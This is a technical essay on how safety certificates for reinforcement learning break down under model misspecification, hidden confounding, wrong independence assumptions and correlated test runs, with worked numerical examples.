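- The model draws the next state from the wrong distribution. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most d, so the average of a value between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) changes by at most d/(1 − γ), or γd/(1 − γ) after discounting.

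Therefore G ≤ Δ_R + γG + γd/(1 − γ). Moving γG to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

G ≤ Δ_R/(1 − γ) + γd/(1 − γ)²

Transition errors carry the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because a wrong transition can put the system in the wrong place for the rest of the run, while a wrong reward affects only one step. Researchers call such results simulation lemmas. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first to Kearns and Singh in 2002 and also notes that reward errors are much less serious than transition errors.

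The bound applies to the predicted value of a given policy, which is what a certificate needs. *Model approximation* (2024), a set of course notes, derives a bound twice as large on how much worse the model's best policy is than the truly best one. The factor of two arises because the model's value estimate may be too high for the first policy and too low for the second.

Lu and colleagues' 2024 preprint defines Δ_P differently, as the largest difference in the probability of any single next state. This makes Δ_P too small for the proof, which multiplies it by the largest possible value when it should add up the differences over all next states.

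A model that wrongly assumes independence can be nearly right about the probability of every single setting and still be far off about an event that covers many settings. Suppose 20 switches are each on half of the time, and a hidden mechanism always leaves an even number of them on, with all such settings equally likely. The factored model treats the switches as independent, so it spreads the probability evenly over all 1,048,576 settings. Its probability for any single setting is off by only about one in a million. But it gives a probability of one half to an odd number of switches being on, which never happens, so the total variation distance between the model and the true distribution is 0.5.

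If each step with an even number of switches on earns a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9, the rewards from the next step onwards are actually worth 9, but only 4.5 under the model. The preprint's formula would allow an error of only about 0.00009. Any 19 of the switches are independent, so checking them in pairs would not reveal the problem either. Defining Δ_P as the total variation distance repairs the proof without changing the form of the bound.

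### The breakdown value

With γ = 0.9 and exact rewards, the bias is at most 90d, so an analyst who can tolerate an error of 0.01 has a breakdown value of d = 0.01/90, or about 0.00011. That tolerance is a thousandth of the largest possible discounted total, which is 10. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is ten times longer and the total can reach 100. The same relative tolerance is then an error of 0.1, which gives a breakdown value of about 0.00001, roughly a tenth of the value at γ = 0.9.

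The bound breaks down at these values, but the policy may do better than the bound suggests. At d = 0.5, the formula allows an error of 45, although no value can exceed 10. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a bound that grows more slowly than d and cannot be improved, even in its constants.

A short argument shows why slower growth is possible. Let the real system and the model start in the same state and follow the same policy. We can match their random moves so that they part with probability at most d in each step. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − d)^t, and until they part, they earn the same rewards. Adding up the discounted losses gives an error of at most

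γd / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd)]

At d = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the sharper formula gives about 8.2 instead of 45, but near d = 0.00011 the two formulas agree almost exactly. The sharper formula mostly helps when the mismatch is already too large for the certificate to be useful.

### A hundred steps with correct marginals

Suppose that a machine has two components, each of which fails with probability 0.01 in every step. A technician resets them before the next step, and harm occurs only if both fail in the same step. The components share a power supply that cuts out in about one step in 200, so their failures often coincide. (The probability of each component's failure taken alone is its marginal probability.)

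| Outcome of one step | Independent model | True process |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.0001 | 0.0050 |
| Only the first fails | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| Only the second fails | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| Neither fails | 0.9801 | 0.9850 |

In the independent model, the risk of harm over 100 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 1 percent, but the true risk is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent. An engineer who compared each component's failure log with the model would not find the error, however long the logs, because the model has both components' individual failure rates exactly right.

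If the operator can accept a risk of 5 percent over the 100 steps, the probability that both components fail together must be at most 0.00051 per step. That is about five times the probability if the failures were independent, and corresponds to a correlation of 0.04 between them. The true correlation is about 0.5. Without any assumption about dependence, the bound on joint failure is 0.01 per step, which allows a risk of up to 63 percent over the run.

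The direction of the error depends on which event counts as harm. If a single failure were enough, the model that assumes independence would predict an 87 percent risk over 100 steps, while the true risk would be 78 percent. The shared power supply concentrates the failures in fewer steps, so such a machine would be safer than the model predicts. An engineer therefore cannot tell whether assuming independence is cautious or reckless without knowing which event the certificate counts as harm.

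*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves a general bound, that a distance of ε per step grows to at most Hε after H steps. The distance between the two columns of the table is 0.0098, so after 100 steps it could be as large as 0.98. Adding this to the predicted 1 percent gives a bound of 99 percent, which is correct but too loose to be useful. The analyst can get a tighter bound by tracking only whether both components have ever failed together. The distance per step is then 0.0049, and the bound falls to 50 percent, fairly close to the true 39 percent.

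The discounted version improves in a similar way. If each joint failure costs 1 and γ = 0.9, the general formula bounds the error at 90 × 0.0098, or 0.88, whereas the actual error is 0.044. *Model approximation* gives a version that uses the range of values the model predicts instead of the largest possible range. Because the technician resets the components, a failure now has no effect on later costs, so the predicted values range over only 1 instead of 10. The bound falls to 0.088, and the breakdown value for a tolerated error of 0.01 rises from 0.00011 to 0.0011. An analyst can calculate this range from the model alone, so there is little reason to report only the general figure.

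### Why tighter certificates can bear less

The certificates of Schnitzer and colleagues have some protection against dependence, although they are designed to reduce the conservatism that provides it. Their planner must find the worst case over all products of probabilities from the intervals. Checking every extreme combination is often too slow, so the method also uses larger sets that are easier to search. A larger set can lower the guaranteed value but never raise it, so the guarantee remains valid.

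In one example, a yes-or-no component has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and a second has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose these are failure probabilities and their true values are 0.4 and 0.2. If the components are independent, both fail with probability 0.08.

The simplest larger set comes from interval arithmetic, which multiplies the endpoints of the intervals. It allows a joint failure probability between 0.02 and 0.18 and gives similar ranges for the other three outcomes. Under one of those ranges, the second component must fail alone with probability at least 0.04. Its total failure probability is 0.2, so the joint failure probability can be at most 0.16, which is still twice the probability under independence.

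The tighter set uses McCormick envelopes, which are inequalities that bound the joint probability h in terms of the two separate probabilities p and q. One of them is h ≤ 0.1p + 0.6q − 0.06. At p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, this limits h to 0.10, so the certificate covers joint probabilities only up to a quarter higher than the 0.08 expected under independence.

Schnitzer and colleagues call the additional distributions in the looser set spurious, and they are right to remove them if the factorization holds. In the aircraft benchmark, with the same uncertainty about each factor, McCormick envelopes raise the guaranteed value to 0.73, from 0.65 with interval arithmetic. But if the components are dependent, the true distribution may be among those removed.

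The margin from 0.08 to 0.10 allows for a hidden common cause. Suppose that this cause switches between bad periods, in which the components fail with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and good periods, in which the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. If each kind of period takes up half of the time, the averages are 0.4 and 0.2, and both components fail together with probability (0.18 + 0.02)/2 = 0.10. The certificate covers this case because a policy that is safe enough at every point in the intervals is also safe enough when the failure probabilities move between those points. So even the exact method has this margin, which covers any hidden common cause that never pushes a component's failure probability outside its interval.

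More data narrow the intervals, and the margin shrinks with them. Since the width falls roughly with the square root of the number of samples, a hundred times as much data makes the intervals about ten times narrower. If they remain centred on 0.4 and 0.2, the largest joint failure probability that each certificate covers is:

| Amount of data | Interval arithmetic | McCormick envelopes |
|---|---|---|
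| Original | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 100 times as much | 0.088 | 0.0802 |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.0808 | 0.080002 |

The margin above 0.08 falls about tenfold per row with interval arithmetic once the intervals are narrow, and about a hundredfold per row with McCormick envelopes. As the data grow, the guaranteed value improves under both certificates, but the dependence they can tolerate approaches zero. If a developer reports only the guaranteed value and the confidence level, readers can't see that this tolerance has shrunk.

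For rare failures, the margin was small from the start. In the 100-step example, the shared power supply raises the joint probability to 0.005, with marginals of 0.01. The tighter certificate would cover this only if the intervals for both components ran from zero to 50 percent, and a few hundred observations would rule out intervals that wide.

### Rectangular uncertainty sets

The same certificates make another simplification that errs towards caution. Robust planning usually assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that each state-action pair has its own set and can take the worst value in it independently of the other pairs. In the ring of computers, one unknown failure probability applies whenever a computer has two working neighbours. A rectangular set allows that probability to be high in one state of the network and low in another, although it is the same number in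 both.

A rectangular uncertainty set makes planning feasible because the planner can work out the worst case one state at a time, but it can overstate the risk. Suppose a robot passes two road crossings, and traffic that avoids one uses the other. The chance of a delay is θ at the first crossing and 0.6 − θ at the second, with θ between 0.2 and 0.4, so the robot should expect 0.6 delays whatever θ is. A rectangular set lets the two chances vary independently, so it allows 0.4 at both crossings and gives a worst case of 0.8 expected delays.

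The rectangular certificate overstates the delays by a third but remains valid, like the separate intervals for the Mars rover. The word "independent" is used for both rectangular sets and factorizations, but in a rectangular set the analyst's uncertainties are assumed to be unrelated, while in a factorization the events themselves are.

The caution that rectangularity adds can't be relied on to make up for a wrong factorization. The amount depends on how strongly the unknown probabilities are linked across states, not on how often components fail together. In the 100-step example, every step has the same distribution, and a rectangular set adds no caution once the two failure probabilities are known.

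An analyst can avoid an overly conservative bound by modelling how traffic on the two roads is linked. If total traffic is fixed, a certificate with the single parameter θ gives a tighter bound of 0.6 delays. But this bound is guaranteed only while the total stays fixed. If a football match fills both roads, the true figure can reach 0.8, which exceeds the tighter bound but is still within the bound from the rectangular certificate.

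### Safe policy improvement

Safe policy improvement uses only data recorded from an old policy. A common method counts how often that policy took each action in each state. If the count for a state-action pair reaches a threshold m, the algorithm treats the pair as known and may change the policy there. Otherwise it keeps the old policy, whose performance is assumed to be acceptable.

In a large environment, this method rarely changes the policy. With 1,000 recorded steps under one action in the ring of 20 computers, the average state occurs about 0.001 times, so a threshold of 50 would keep the old policy in nearly every state. If the engineer knows the factorization, the algorithm can instead count the combined conditions of each computer and its two neighbours. If the eight combinations are equally common, each occurs about 125 times for each computer and passes the threshold. The algorithm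 is then allowed to change the policy in every state, including the many that never occurred in the records.

A wrong factorization makes this fallback fail. Suppose two computers on opposite sides of the ring share a cooling fan, so each is likely to overheat while the other is down, but the list of parents leaves out this link. The algorithm counts 125 observations for a combination of neighbours and treats it as known, even if the other computer on the fan was working in all 125. With counts over whole states, the algorithm would have classified the situation where that computer is down as new and kept the old policy. With the wrong factorization, it classifies that situation as known, and the new policy may then enter it often.

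An algorithm can also learn the structure from data by searching for the parents of each component, then use the result as if an engineer had supplied it. The certificate must then account for the chance that the learned structure is wrong. If the search misses a true parent with probability at most 5 percent, and the remaining steps fail with probability at most 0.01 percent, the whole certificate holds with probability at least 94.99 percent. Reporting 99.99 percent would leave out the risk from the search, which is nearly all of the total. Even the 5 percent usually depends on further assumptions, such as a limit on the number of parents per component and enough variation in the records to reveal each parent. In the fan example, no search could find the missing link if both computers had always been working.

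Optimisation adds to the danger because a planner that chooses the policy with the best predicted value tends to select one whose value the model overestimates. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* (2023) describes this problem for models that cannot represent the true dynamics. There may be no model in the class that predicts every policy's value well, and the chosen policy may have a high predicted value but perform poorly in reality. The paper's guarantee includes a term for this misspecification. A factored model belongs to a restricted class of this kind, because a product formula cannot represent the shared power supply, whatever probabilities the analyst sets.

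The mismatch in the bias formula is hard to measure because it is the largest over all states and actions, including those missing from the records. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second simulation lemma that uses the average mismatch in the recorded situations, which is easier to estimate. But this lemma adds a term for how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the old one's. An engineer can keep that term small by allowing only small changes to the policy. In the example of the neglected neighbour, that limit would have ruled out going from 5 percent downtime to 50 in one step.

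Another approach is to drop the assumption that components change independently. Deng, Devic and Juba's *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* presents an efficient learning algorithm for states with several components. The algorithm assumes instead that the long-run value is a weighted sum of known functions, each of which involves only a few components. This is still a structural assumption, but it is about the value rather than about how the components change. If two components do harm only when both fail, one of the functions would have to involve both. The engineer would then have to decide in advance which combinations matter, and could no longer get their probability by multiplying the probabilities of the separate failures.

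## What happens when an unrecorded cause shaped the data?

*Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* allows for a misspecified model, but still assumes that the next states in the log follow each action with their true probabilities. This assumption fails if the earlier decision-maker acted on information missing from the log.

Suppose a human operator used to control the delivery robot, and a developer now proposes a policy that always crosses roads at once. The log covers 1,000 arrivals at a road. The operator crossed at once on 500 of them and waited on the other 500. Of the 500 immediate crossings, 10 (2 percent) ended in a collision.

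The operator could also see approaching cars, which the log doesn't record:

| Situation | Arrivals | Operator crossed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Car too close | 50 | 10 |
| Road clear | 950 | 490 |

The new policy cannot detect the cars, so it would cross on all 50 dangerous arrivals, and its collision rate would be 5 percent, not 2 percent.

### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation uses the log of one policy to estimate how another would perform. A standard method weights each logged action by the probability that the new policy would take it divided by the probability that the old policy took it. The new policy always crosses at once, so an immediate crossing gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and a wait gets a weight of 0. The estimated collision rate is (10 × 2)/1,000, or 2 percent. For a run with several decisions, the method multiplies the weights, so five immediate crossings in a row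 get a weight of 32.

The unrecorded cars make the denominator wrong. The operator crossed immediately half of the time overall, but only 20 percent of the time when a car was close. If the log recorded the cars, each of the 10 collisions would get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the estimate would be 50/1,000, the correct 5 percent.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, call the missing condition sequential ignorability. It requires each logged action, given the recorded history, to be independent of what would happen under every possible sequence of actions. They argue that observational data almost always violate it when nobody knows the old policy. Doctors, for example, act on how a patient looks and on conversations that never enter the records. The condition is easier to defend when an algorithm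 with known inputs made the decisions, although Namkoong and colleagues note that automated systems at technology companies also use features that nobody logs.

### The tolerance of a 2 percent harm rate

An analyst who sees only the log can still use Tan's Λ to bound how much the hidden information changed the operator's odds of crossing. The recorded odds were 1 to 1. With a car close by, they were 10 to 40, a factor of 4 lower, so the true Λ in this example is 4.

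Nobody knows how many of the 500 waits would have ended in a collision if the operator had crossed. Under a bound of Λ, that share could be at most Λ times the share among the actual crossings, or 0.02Λ. The new policy would cross in both halves of the log, so its worst-case harm is

½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.02Λ = 0.01(1 + Λ)

The upper bound on harm is 2 percent at Λ = 1 and reaches 5 percent at Λ = 4. A claim that harm is at most 5 percent therefore has a breakdown value of 4.

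If the old policy took the action with probability p, the observed harm can grow by a factor of at most p + (1 − p)Λ. This follows from a bound that Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) use in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*. Hidden influence must therefore be much stronger to invalidate the certificate when the old policy already behaved like the new one. With the same 2 percent of observed harm, the breakdown value would be 2.7 if the operator had crossed at once on 10 percent of arrivals, and 16 if the operator had done so on 90 percent.

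A cruder calculation gives a lower breakdown value for the same data. The correct weights of any two crossings differ by at most a factor of Λ, so this calculation gives every collision Λ times the weight of a safe crossing. After rescaling, the worst case is 0.02Λ/(0.02Λ + 0.98), which reaches 5 percent at Λ ≈ 2.6. This bound is valid but too cautious, because it leaves out the requirement that the correct weights have a known average. Developers who report a breakdown value should therefore say which calculation they used.

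The review *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an evaluation despite hidden causes when the range of possible values is narrow. This advice holds only if the analyst chose a large enough Λ. At Λ = 1.1, the computed range for the robot's collision rate would be 1.9 to 2.1 percent, which is narrow but excludes the true rate of 5 percent.

### Several decisions in a row

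Suppose now that each delivery involves five roads. On 5 percent of evenings, a football match makes a collision certain for a robot that never waits. The operator knows about the match but is only slightly more careful, crossing at once with probability 41.6 percent at each road instead of 50. The probability that the operator crosses all five roads immediately is then 1.25 percent on match evenings, compared with 3.125 percent overall. Match evenings are therefore underrepresented by a factor of 2.5 among the logged deliveries with five immediate crossings, so only 2 percent of those deliveries end in a collision, while the true harm rate for a robot that never waits is 5 percent.

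At each road, the match changes the operator's odds by a factor of only 1.4. When one hidden cause lasts through n decisions, the worst-case factor is ((1 + Λ)/2)ⁿ, so the tolerance per decision shrinks quickly. (With the cruder calculation, it is about 1.2 for five decisions.)

The result is very different if the danger at each road comes from a separate car, unrelated to the others. Each of the five crossings then contributes about 0.4 percentage points of the observed harm. Each contribution can still grow by a factor of (1 + Λ)/2, but the contributions add up instead of multiplying. The largest Λ at which harm stays within 5 percent is:

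| Decisions per delivery | One cause lasting all evening | A new cause at each road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 4.1 |

So the breakdown value itself depends on a structural assumption, namely how long the hidden cause lasts.

Namkoong and colleagues give an extreme example in which the actions have no effect at all. A hidden coin toss determines whether the outcome is good, and also makes one of two actions somewhat more likely at every step. With Γ = 2 and ten decisions, 97 percent of the runs that always took the first action have good outcomes, compared with 3 percent of the runs that always took the second. The true chance of a good outcome is 50 percent whichever action is taken. Even with unlimited data, off-policy evaluation would rate the first action far above the second.

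### Restrictions on the hidden cause

The worst case is severe when a hidden cause can affect many decisions, so researchers assume limits on its influence. Namkoong and colleagues assume that it affects only one decision, at a known time. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They argue that a doctor's first decision about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded illnesses, while later treatment follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

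In a simulation with up to five steps, they compared a policy that gives antibiotics immediately with one that does not. A hidden variable influenced the simulated doctors' first decision with strength Γ = 5. The conclusion that immediate antibiotics are better held up to Γ = 5.6 with their method, but only up to 1.75 with a naive bound that scales every outcome by Γ in the worst direction. Γ = 5.6 covers any hidden cause with strength up to Λ = √5.6 ≈ 2.4 on Tan's scale.

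The other simulation compares two communication programmes for children with autism who speak very little. The adaptive programme starts with language therapy and adds a speech-generating device for children who respond slowly, while the other uses the device throughout. With no hidden influence in the data, the new bounds still showed an advantage for the adaptive programme up to Γ = 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the naive bound. In another version, the adaptive programme was actually worse, but a hidden cause of strength 2 made it look better under standard evaluation. The new bounds at Γ = 2 correctly showed that hidden influence could explain the apparent advantage.

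These simulations satisfy the one-decision restriction by design. They show that the method gives a much more informative bound than the naive one, but they don't show that the restriction holds in real hospitals. If doctors also used unrecorded information later in the treatment, the value of 5.6 would no longer apply. Namkoong and colleagues write that even two to five confounded decisions would require new methods.

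Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow a hidden cause to act at every step of an endless process. They compare how often the new and old policies visit each recorded state, and assume that the ratio of these frequencies is the same for every value of the hidden cause. They say this assumption covers both a cause drawn afresh at each step and one fixed for each person, such as socio-economic status.

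The claim about fixed causes does not hold in general. Suppose a therapy helps one kind of patient and does nothing for another, and the records don't show which is which. A policy that prescribes more of it increases the time the first kind of patient spends in good health but not the time the second kind does, so the ratio differs between them. Bruns-Smith and Zhou list socio-economic status as a likely violation of their own similar assumption.

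In Kallus and Zhou's simplest experiment, the old policy seems to choose evenly between two actions, but a hidden variable sets the probability of one of them to either 1/4 or 3/4. This corresponds to Λ = 3, and at that setting their bounds contained the true value in every version of the environment they tried. They report ranges of values, not a breakdown value.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume that the hidden cause is memoryless, meaning it is independent of the past once we know the current recorded state. Under some further conditions, this holds exactly when the current recorded state and action predict the next state as well as the whole recorded history does. An analyst can therefore look for violations by checking whether earlier states improve the prediction. If they do, the analyst can add them to the state.

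They applied this to hospital records of sepsis patients, with 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Adding the two previous states improved predictions, but adding a third or fourth did not detectably help. To choose Λ, they left out recorded variables one at a time, which changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.42 at the 90th percentile and 2.48 at the 99th. As Λ rose from 1 to 2.5, the recommended treatments shifted from fluids towards vasopressors. The recommendations were therefore already changing when the assumed hidden influence was comparable to that of recorded variables. The shift does not occur at a single value of Λ, and the true effects of the recommended treatments on these patients are unknown.

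A simulation with known outcomes gives a clearer test. A hidden cause made an aggressive treatment look beneficial, although choosing it at all five steps would lose 2.5 points compared with a moderate treatment. The hidden cause also tended to persist, which violated the memoryless assumption. Ordinary learning produced a policy that lost 2.34 points. The robust method with Λ = 3 reduced the loss to 1.86, and to 1.64 when the state included the previous step. Both robust policies were still far worse than always choosing the moderate treatment.

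Even if an unrecorded cause has no memory, its effects can build up through the recorded state. In a simple linear model, Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that the gap between the ordinary and worst-case values grows at most linearly with the number of steps if disturbances die out, but can grow exponentially if they grow over time. For a fixed number of steps, the upper bound on the gap grows only logarithmically with Λ.

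### Certificates for systems with latent variables

Jing and Nakahira use the same memoryless assumption to build a safety certificate that works while the system is running. An ordinary certificate function predicts the next state under each action and rejects actions that lead out of the safe region. If the predictions come from a confounded log, the certificate may approve unsafe actions.

Suppose roads are icy half of the time, and gentle braking works 99 percent of the time on dry roads and 60 percent of the time on icy ones. A driver who can see the ice brakes gently 90 percent of the time on dry roads and 10 percent of the time on icy ones. In the driver's log, gentle braking works 95 percent of the time. A controller that cannot see the ice and always brakes gently would succeed only 79.5 percent of the time, although neither the car nor the roads have changed.

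Jing and Nakahira's certificate starts from a backup policy. For each visible state, it uses the probability that the system would stay safe until the end if the backup policy took over now. For each possible action, it also uses the probability of staying safe if the controller took that action and the backup policy then took over. The controller may take an action only if this second probability is at least as high as its average over the actions the backup policy might choose.

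At least one action always passes, because the best option cannot be worse than the average. Each permitted action keeps the expected probability of safety from falling, so if that probability starts above 1 − ε, its expected value stays at or above 1 − ε throughout the run. This also protects against states that are still safe but from which no action can prevent an accident, such as driving fast past a bus when a child may be behind it.

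The certificate needs these probabilities for a controller that cannot see the hidden variable, and they can't be read directly from the log. One solution that Jing and Nakahira describe uses a mediator, a recorded variable that carries the whole effect of the action. In a car, this might be brake pressure. The analyst first estimates how the pedal changes the pressure, then how the pressure changes the car's motion, averaging over the pedal positions that drivers chose. This average weights the ice by how often it naturally occurs. The method fails if the ice affects the pressure other than through the driver's use of the pedal, as it does with anti-lock brakes, which reduce the pressure when the wheels slip.

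This approach needs no Λ. If its assumptions hold, the guarantee is valid no matter how strong the hidden variable is. But the guarantee doesn't allow for a mediator that only roughly satisfies those assumptions.

Jing and Nakahira tested the new certificate in a simulated car that had to obey a changing speed limit for ten steps on roads of unknown slipperiness. The human drivers in the log braked harder on slippery roads. The new certificate met its target of 80 percent long-term safety. An ordinary certificate that used the logged frequencies missed the target, even though its actions satisfied its own safety condition. However, the simulation supplied the new certificate with unbiased probabilities, so the experiment did not test whether an analyst could recover them from a confounded log.

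### Instruments

An analyst can also use an instrument to limit how much a hidden cause could distort an estimate. An instrument is a recorded variable that influences the action, is unrelated to the hidden causes, and affects the outcome only through the action. For example, if a company assigns operators to shifts at random and some drive the robot faster than others, the assignment is an instrument for speed. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) combines an instrument with a limit on Λ to get tighter bounds than the limit alone would give. The paper applies these bounds to the effect of public health insurance on emergency visits in Oregon, but it covers a single treatment rather than a sequence of decisions.

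A weak instrument may leave many possible answers. Lin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments*, ask whether an analyst can still find a small change that is sure to help on average. Suppose half of the robot's trips are slow and half are fast, and the analyst can learn from the instrument only that the benefits of a little extra speed on the two kinds of trip add up to 2. The benefits for slow and fast trips could be 3 and −1, or 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. An analyst who believes they are 3 and −1 would speed up slow trips by three units and slow down fast trips by one. If they are actually 0 and 2, this does harm, changing the total benefit by 3 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2.

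The pair with the smallest sum of squares is 1 and 1. Speeding up both kinds of trip equally brings a benefit of 2, whichever pair is true. Lin and Syrgkanis prove a general version of this result. Among all responses that fit the instrument, the one with the smallest average squared slope gives a direction of change that cannot reduce the average outcome if the change is small enough. They also show that the usual choice, the response with the smallest average squared value, can lead to harm.

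With finite data, their main method requires a limit on how badly the analyst's set of candidate functions misses the true response, which they acknowledge is hard to justify. They therefore offer a simpler method for unknown misspecification, which requires only that the best approximation among the candidates fits the instrument's effects better than assuming no response at all. This requirement is much weaker, but so is the result compared with a safety certificate. It guarantees a better average after a small change but sets no bound on harm, and it still needs a valid instrument. If the company gave its fastest operators the quietest routes, the instrument would be invalid and the recommended change could be harmful.

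### Harm to individuals and the choice of copula

Some safety claims depend on an unrecorded relationship even when there is no hidden common cause. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) counts an action as harmful to a person if the outcome is worse than that person would have had under a reference action. In the paper's example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but is the worse option in half of the cases. Surgery only the first time gives a total of 29 and halves the rate of harm. The paper's algorithm subtracts a penalty for the estimated harm rate from each outcome, then learns a policy in the usual way.

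Estimating the harm rate requires two assumptions. One is that no hidden cause affects both the action and what follows. The other is a copula, a formula that combines the separate distributions of two variables into a joint distribution. With the common Gaussian copula and normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

Φ(−d/σ), where σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, d is the average advantage of the action, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the outcome under each action, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two outcomes.

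Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 1:

| Assumed correlation ρ | Patients harmed by surgery |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3% |
| 0.7 | 9.8% |
| 0 | 24% |
| −0.9 | 30% |

We cannot determine from data which row is right, because no patient has both surgery and medication at the same decision. Even a perfect randomised trial with unlimited patients would reveal only the separate outcome distributions for surgery and medication, which are identical in every row. Unlike ice and fog, the two outcomes can never be recorded together.

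Li, Wu and Shi acknowledge this and recommend treating ρ as a sensitivity parameter. A claim that surgery harms at most 10 percent of patients fails if the correlation is below about 0.70, the breakdown value.

Varying ρ tests the strength of the dependence but not the choice of copula. The Gaussian copula never gives a harm rate above 31 percent in this example, but other copulas allow up to 62 percent. The rate reaches 62 percent if the 62 percent of patients with the worst outcomes under surgery are those who would have had the best outcomes under medication, while surgery greatly helps everyone else. Such an extreme pattern may be implausible, but it fits the same data.

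A hidden common cause can also raise the harm rate. If doctors chose surgery for patients who were already healthier, its true average advantage might be 0.5 points instead of 1. With ρ still at 0.7, the harm rate would rise from about 10 percent to 26 percent. An analyst who tests only the copula would miss this, so a claim about individual harm needs a breakdown frontier that covers both the choice of copula and the assumption of no hidden common cause.

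## What happens when test runs are correlated or differ from deployment?

A developer can avoid the problems of a confounded log by testing the new policy directly. The certificate then requires that the test runs be independent of one another and that deployment resemble the tests.

### Runs without failures

Suppose a robot completes 3,000 test runs without a failure. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent at p = 0.001, so the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001. A common shortcut for calculating this bound is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

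Now suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 street scenes, each repeated 30 times with trivial changes. If the robot always passes or always fails a given scene, the repeats add no information, so the developer has only 100 independent tests and the bound rises to about 0.03.

For weaker correlation, survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same group. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 6.8. The 3,000 runs are then equivalent to about 441 independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly 0.007.

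This figure is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas the chance of seeing no failures depends on more than ρ. Suppose a few scenes are hard, and the robot fails 20 percent of its runs on those and none on the others. The correlation is then about 0.2. Thirty runs almost always expose a hard scene, so 100 clean scenes imply that at most 3 percent of scenes are hard, and the bound on the failure rate is 0.006. If instead 20 of the 100 groups of 30 runs each contain exact copies of a single run, and the other 80 contain independent runs, the average correlation is also 0.2, but the developer has 2,420 independent runs and a bound of 0.0012.

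By the design effect, the tests no longer support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.002 once ρ exceeds about 0.035. More repeats of the same scenes would barely raise this breakdown value, because at ρ = 0.2 a hundred groups of any size provide no more information than 500 independent runs. The developer needs new scenes to raise it substantially. The developer also can't estimate ρ from these tests, because they produced no failures that could show whether failures cluster.

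### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who has seen no failures must therefore get a judgement about correlation from elsewhere. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to include doubt about independence in the calculation. Their model has two unknowns: the probability x that a run fails, and the probability λ that a run fails if the previous one failed. Independence means λ = x, while λ > x means that failures come in bursts. The probability of n runs without failure is

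(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ = 1, either all the runs fail or none do, so the probability that all n runs pass is 1 − x for every n. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior probability for every combination of x and λ, which hardly anyone could justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few probabilities. The method then finds the prior that agrees with them and leaves the least confidence in the claim after the tests. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao ask for the confidence θ that x meets an engineering goal ε stricter than the required bound b, the probability φ₁ that successive runs are negatively correlated, and the probability φ₂ that they are positively correlated.

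The worst prior for failure-free tests puts the good systems exactly at the goal, and the positively correlated ones just above b with λ = 1. The remaining confidence in the bound is approximately

θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ − φ₂)e^(−nb) + φ₂]

Take b = 10⁻⁴, a target from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and θ = 70 percent. Confidence in the bound develops like this:

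| Tests without failure | Independence assumed | 5% doubt (φ₂ = 0.05) | 5% doubt, but 70% confidence in no faults at all (ε = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 40,000 | 98.8% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84% | 93% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 41% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.06% | 93% |

In the third column, the assessor eventually loses confidence as successful tests accumulate. A system exactly at the goal would have a 0.005 percent chance of passing a million tests without a failure, while a worse system with perfectly correlated runs would nearly always pass them all. Salako and Zhao note that such a result might have ordinary causes, such as test cases that are too easy or a checking program that misses failures.

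Even a small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the bound. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 failure-free tests support a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99 percent confidence if the tests are independent. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35 percent, the bound rises to 0.1. The bound also worsens suddenly as doubt grows. With θ = 70 percent, the formula gives 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ at a doubt of 0.2 percent, but above about 0.26 percent no small bound reaches 99 percent confidence.

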